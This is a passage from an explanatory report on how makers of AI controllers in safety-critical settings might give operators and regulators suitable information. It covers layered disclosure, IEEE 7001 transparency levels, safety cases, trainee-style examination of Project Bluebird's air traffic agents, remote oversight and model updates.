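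Boeing also changed its position on training and recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots in January 2020. But evidence about operators can be unreliable. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that during recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The case is strong evidence against the idea that keeping information from operators necessarily helps anyone else. It also shows why regulators should be suspicious when a maker says that operators would find something distracting. A 120-word description of MCAS would have taken about half a minute to read in a two-hour course. The case is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a few sentences could describe MCAS accurately. Nobody can do that for a network with 4,417 learned numbers, so its maker may have to choose between a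 short explanation and an accurate one, which Boeing never had to do.

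## Proposals for serving both

Layered disclosure is meant to avoid a choice between a short explanation and an accurate one. The system stores a detailed record of each decision, from which software produces a short view for the operator and a full view for the regulator. Other proposals adjust the level of transparency for each audience, make explanations part of the safety case, examine the AI as if it were a trainee, or move detail from the screen into operator training.

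### One record and two views

In an earlier example, the tank's neural controller opened the valve from 40% to 65% because the level had dropped to 1.8 metres and the outflow had risen to 16 litres per second. The table shows how layered disclosure might present that decision. Some of the details are invented.

| Part of the record | Operator's view | Regulator's view |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Valve opening from 40% to 65% | The command and the measured valve position, with times |
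| Reasons | Level low, outflow high | Exact readings, and the opening the AI would have chosen with a normal outflow (50%) or a normal level (48%) |
| Forecast | Back to 2 m in about 12 minutes | The predicted level for each minute, with its uncertainty |
| Limits | Nothing, because every check passed | The result of each check and the threshold it used |
| Model | Version 7 | Version 7, with links to its test results and approval |
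| Screen and response | Not shown | The exact words on the screen and what the operator did |

The tank produces 86,400 of these records a day, so a regulator would mostly use totals, such as how often the forecast was wrong by more than 10 centimetres. It would open individual records when a total looked odd.

The two views can still disagree if the software that shortens the record leaves out the wrong thing. The plant can check for this in three ways:

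- Run the shortening software again on the stored record and compare the result with the words that were on the screen.
- Set each input back to its normal value and rerun the controller. Here either change moves the valve by at least 15 points, so both reasons on the screen are genuine. If an input missing from the screen moves the valve by more than, say, 5 points, the operator's view has left out something important.
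- Compare the forecast with the measured level 12 minutes later.

For a small network, these checks are cheap. The tank's network needs about 4,300 multiplications to choose an opening. Running it three times for every decision in a day, once as it happened and once with each of its two inputs reset, takes

86,400 × 3 × 4,300 ≈ 1.1 billion multiplications

A laptop can do that in seconds, so the plant can check every decision, including the few made when the tank is nearly full. A network that reads camera images would need far more computation, so its maker would probably check only a sample and have to include dangerous situations deliberately.

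The main objection is that two views can agree with each other and both be wrong. If the outflow sensor sticks at 16, the screen and the full record will both show a high outflow. The first two checks will pass, and only the forecast will reveal the problem. An error or omission in a single source can also affect everyone who relies on it. When Boeing took MCAS out of the draft manual, the pilots and the FAA's training board both lost the information. A regulator that accepts layered disclosure should therefore decide what the record must contain, and the maker should need permission to remove anything from it.

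Some designs already work partly like this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) proposes a single system for power grids, railways and air traffic. One of its functions assists the operator, while others check compliance with regulations and monitor the AI's behaviour for a supervisor or regulator. Project Bluebird, the British air traffic project, has gone further by building a simulator that can log a whole run but shows air traffic controllers only selected parts of an AI agent's plan. Neither shows that a regulator has approved a system on the basis of such records.

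### Graded levels for each audience

IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a standard for transparency in 2021 called IEEE 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which they helped write. It has five audiences:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

Each audience has its own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5. The table compares the levels for a user and a certifier, based on the draft's definitions for robots and on two worked examples.

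| Level | User | Safety certifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A technical specification and evidence of how the maker checked the system |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A high-level model of the robot that the certifier can run |
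| 4 and 5 | A "what would you do if…?" function at level 4, with level 5 left undefined | Further evidence, which may include source code, test materials and the origin of the training data |

Each audience has its own score, and a high score for one does not require a high score for another. In one example, a company planning a cleaning robot for hospitals chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for certifiers. It writes down that users don't need more because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. Having to give such reasons is one of the standard's best features. The maker of the tank's AI would have to explain why its screen had no "Why?" button, and a regulator could disagree.

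The scores show that a feature exists, but not that it works. An assessor checks whether the "why" function is present, so a function that gives misleading reasons could pass, even though the draft's definition of transparency requires information to be honest. The minimum is also very low, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. A tank controller with a user manual and no evidence for the regulator would comply. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading.

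Another weakness of the scale for users is that it has no separate level for the system's current state, next action and expected result, which operators generally value most. A maker could raise its score from 2 to 3 by adding a function that operators have no time to use. Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations can make people overconfident in a model.

Both worked examples, the cleaning robot and a talking teddy bear, are fictional. They show how to fill in an assessment but provide no evidence that doing so makes a system safer. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard keeps five levels for each audience. Winfield and colleagues hoped that standards for particular fields would follow. A standard for control rooms could put plans and alarms at the lowest level of the user scale,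 so that every system would have to provide them.

### Explanations as a claim in the safety case

A third proposal is to treat the operator's explanation as a safety feature that needs its own evidence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It sets out a structured argument for Project Bluebird's digital twin, a simulation of British airspace built from real flight data, in which researchers train and test AI agents. The argument has the same form as a safety case, but it is meant to show only that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, not that an agent could safely control traffic.

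The last of its 11 main claims is that the agents "can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity". As in Bluebird's transparency sessions, the display shows an agent's planned route and circles the aircraft that influenced the decision. It can also imitate the paper strips on which air traffic controllers note their plans. Controllers then judge whether the circled aircraft are the ones they would have considered relevant.

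Keane and colleagues describe the argument as a map of the evidence still needed, and do not say they have proved this claim. They leave parts of EASA's guidance on safety and explainability for later work. The claim about explanations has no numerical threshold, though other claims already have one. For example, the twin's language model must create the right traffic scenario in 100% of a set of basic tests.

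Expert judgement alone could not establish that claim. An air traffic controller can say whether the circled aircraft make sense, but not whether the agent used them. Suppose an agent turns flight A, and the display circles flight B, which is on a crossing path. Every expert might agree that B is the reason, even though the agent would have turned A anyway. Researchers can easily test this in the twin by moving B out of the way and running the agent again. If the agent still turns A, the circle was wrong. They can also move aircraft that weren't circled to see whether the display missed any that affected the agent's decision.

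A safety case would also need evidence that the explanation helps someone. The maker of the tank's AI might claim that operators who see the screen miss fewer than one in ten dangerous valve commands. Twenty-nine independent simulator trials without a miss would support that claim with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A claim of fewer than one miss in a hundred would need 299 trials without a miss. These trials are far more practical than testing an AI for billions of hours, but their results would be valid only if the operators didn't know that a fault was coming.

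The main objection is that a maker could rely on the operator to make up for a weak machine. If the safety case counts on people to catch nine dangerous commands out of ten, the AI can issue ten times as many as it could without them for the same overall risk. A regulator could limit this by setting a minimum standard for the AI and its safety monitor that assumes no help from the operator. The maker could then use the evidence about explanations to show additional protection, but not as a substitute for meeting that standard.

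### Examining an AI like a trainee

Project Bluebird has also tested its agents on exercises for trainee air traffic controllers. For *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course at the training college of the air traffic company NATS. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. The course follows requirements set by the UK's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

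Agents can practise on the training exercises but cannot see the examination exercises in advance. For the examination, an instructor watches an agent control three 30-minute simulations and writes a report on each. The instructor grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then studies the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each competency. The agent must be satisfactory in all of them to pass.

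The researchers examined the rule-based Hawk and the route-planning Falcon in January 2025. They revised Hawk and examined it again in August.

| Competency | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
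| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessor commented that both agents kept the aircraft far enough apart, but trainees must also give instructions that would keep aircraft separated if no further instruction followed, for instance because the radio failed. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured this, and one unsafe instruction. A simple count of aircraft that came too close would have missed all seven safety failures.

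This kind of report suits both audiences because the regulator gets an independent judgement linked to existing legal requirements, and air traffic controllers get a description of the agent's weaknesses in their own professional terms. The judgements are also fairly consistent. At least seven instructors marked each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was about as high for the agents as for the trainees.

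But a short examination reveals much less about an AI than about a person. Three exercises last 1.5 hours in total. If the aircraft stay apart throughout, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which they come too close is

3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 per hour

Nobody would accept that rate. Examiners can pass human trainees after so few exercises partly because someone who uses a sound technique three times probably understands it and will use it again, and because examiners know what mistakes trainees usually make. An AI could complete three exercises perfectly and then fail in a way no trainee would, so the regulator would still need large-scale testing.

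Some of the improvement in Hawk's second result may also be specific to the exercises used. Carvell and colleagues mention only three examination exercises for the agents, so Hawk may have faced the same three again after its developers had read the first reports. Keane and colleagues write that the college has 12 versions of the assessment, which would allow a fresh set for each attempt.

The examination doesn't yet cover how well an agent informs the people around it. Communication and human factors are among the six competencies for human trainees, but the researchers left both out for the agents. This may change, as *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans to examine another Bluebird agent in four areas, one of which is interpretability, including standard phraseology and logical coherence. The simulator would also allow deeper questioning.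 According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), air traffic controllers can question and replay an agent's runs, look at its planned manoeuvres and take over individual aircraft.

Bluebird has so far used the results to improve its agents, not to get one approved. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss more formal arrangements with the regulator. Hawk and Falcon are not learned models, so their results do not show how well such an examination would expose a neural network's faults.

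### Moving detail into training

The last proposal is to teach operators how the AI usually behaves, so the live display needs fewer words. An operator who has practised with the tank's simulator can tell from "level low, outflow high" how far the valve will close when the outflow returns to normal, whereas an untrained operator would need another sentence on the screen.

The first two user levels in IEEE 7001, a manual and an interactive simulation, would suit this purpose. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest more active methods. Their interface would let operators explore a problem themselves and would show them patterns in their own decisions. A tank operator might learn, for example, that they usually override the AI during rain, even when its forecast is right.

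The evidence for moving detail into training is indirect because it consists of controllers' opinions. Air traffic controllers in several studies said they had little use for detailed explanations in live traffic but would value them in training or after a shift. A direct test would give one group of operators the detail on the screen and another group the same detail in a course, then present both with a simulated fault several months later. The delay is essential because people forget, and operators seldom see the faults that most need explaining.

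The main objection to moving detail from the screen into training is that operators may forget what a course taught them, while a warning light works the same way three years after installation. Some information therefore has to stay on the screen, such as a failed sensor or a valve that has not responded to a command. Detail that is supposedly being moved may also be dropped altogether, as happened when MCAS was removed from the manual and not covered in the pilots' course. A regulator could prevent such omissions by asking where each item has gone, how often operators will practise it, and what proportion of them still remember it after six months.

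### When the operator is remote or absent

All these proposals become harder to apply when nobody is sitting at the screen. EASA's 2024 concept paper left Level 3, advanced automation, to later guidance. The June 2026 draft covers Level 3, and EASA said when announcing it that the operator may be remote or absent. In its September conference paper, EASA lists questions for authorities to raise, including who remains responsible for a decision, but it does not answer that one.

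The June draft has two new forms of oversight, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor.

A remote operator still needs the operator's share of the information, but in a different form. Someone who has been watching the tank for an hour knows that the outflow rose at noon. Someone who has just received an alert does not, so the alert has to include a short history as well as the current state. Remote operators may also have several systems to look after. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each drone raises an alert about once in five hours, and each alert takes three minutes to deal with. That makes four alerts an hour. The chance that another arrives while the operator is handling the first is about

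1 − e^(−4 × 3/60) ≈ 18%

The calculation assumes that alerts are unrelated, but a storm could trigger ten at once. The display therefore has to show which drone to deal with first and how long the others can wait, which a pilot flying one aircraft doesn't need to know.

If there is no operator, the information has to go to several recipients. The table shows how this might work for a tank at an unstaffed waterworks.

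| Information | What an operator on site does with it | Who needs it when nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Water level, valve position and alarms | Takes over or shuts the inlet | The safety monitor or oversight system, with an engineer on call |
| Planned actions and expected results | Anticipates problems | The oversight system, and staff at plants that depend on the water |
| Warnings about unfamiliar conditions | Watches more closely or switches the AI off | The oversight system and the engineer on call |
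| Gradual changes over weeks | Notices them through experience | The operating organisation, in a scheduled review |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. An operator who works beside a system every day may notice that the valve has started moving more often, and tell an engineer. Once the operator has gone, nobody will notice unless the operating organisation makes someone responsible for watching for such changes. The regulator may also lose a source of reports about problems that the maker did not expect.

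Passengers may need information too. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), an opinion article by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, says that air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft without a pilot on board to make or supervise every decision. It argues that certifying the machine is not enough and that the rules must also define its authority. If such an aircraft diverts, its passengers need to know where they will land and whether they have to do anything. Air traffic controllers need its new route, and emergency crews may need to know where it will land.

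The safety case also has to change, because it can no longer rely on an operator. If operators used to catch nine out of ten dangerous situations, ten times as many will now reach the automatic protection. To compensate, equipment such as the tank's float switch would need a failure rate ten times lower, an improvement of one safety integrity level.

An oversight system could provide some of that protection, but the regulator would then have to assess two systems. It would need evidence that they don't fail together, for example because both use the same level sensor. The regulator would also have to ask what happens when the AI gives up control. Keane and colleagues suggest that an agent could do this when traffic moves outside the conditions the twin was designed for. That is sensible only if a person or another system is ready to take over.

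### When the model changes after approval

An update can make operators' understanding of a model out of date. Regulators have procedures for keeping their files current, and some, such as the FDA, can approve a plan for future changes in advance. Operators may get only a new version number. EASA's September paper mentions model updates as a source of changed behaviour, but none of its suggested questions for authorities covers how operators will learn about them.

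Hawk is a useful example, although it has never controlled live traffic. In January 2025, three aircraft under its control failed to reach their required altitudes for leaving the sector. An air traffic controller working with that version would have learned to check exit altitudes. By August, Hawk no longer made this error and was also moving aircraft into position earlier to avoid conflicts. A controller who knew only the January version might have taken an early turn for a mistake and cancelled it. An update is more dangerous when it makes the AI worse at something that operators have stopped checking because the old version always got it right.

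The maker can find such differences by running both versions on the same situations. Suppose the tank has stored a decision every second for 30 days, or 2,592,000 in total. The new version chooses a valve opening more than 5 points away from the old one in 0.4% of them:

2,592,000 × 0.004 = 10,368 decisions

No operator could read 10,368 comparisons. But if most of them occur when the outflow rises suddenly, the maker can summarise them in a sentence: "When outflow jumps, version 8 opens the valve further, to about 60% instead of 50%." The regulator receives the complete comparison and can check that the summary covers the most important differences. This applies layered disclosure to a change of version instead of a single decision. The maker must also compare the versions in simulated emergencies, because 30 ordinary days may not include any.

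A briefing does not prove that operators have understood an update, so before installing it the plant could show each of them ten short situations and ask what the new version will do. If most still predict the old behaviour, they need practice in the simulator before the new version goes live. The test would also give the regulator direct evidence of whether operators understand the update, whereas a signed attendance sheet shows only that they attended the briefing.

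If five crews run the tank on rotating shifts and the maker updates the model on a Monday, some operators may not hear about it until their next shift on Thursday. The plant can delay the update until every crew has been briefed, or show the main change on the screen until each operator has confirmed it. It should do the same if it returns to the old version after a problem, because some operators will have learned the new one by then.

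Frequent updates would make this unworkable. With a new version every week, operators would have to learn 52 sets of changes a year, and the trainee-style examination would need repeating each time. The maker could group minor improvements into one or two releases a year and reserve immediate updates for dangerous faults. An urgent fix may have to go in before all the crews know about it. Until they do, the plant could let the AI control the valve only within a narrower range of levels, such as 1.5 to 2.5 metres, and have operators set it by hand outside that range.
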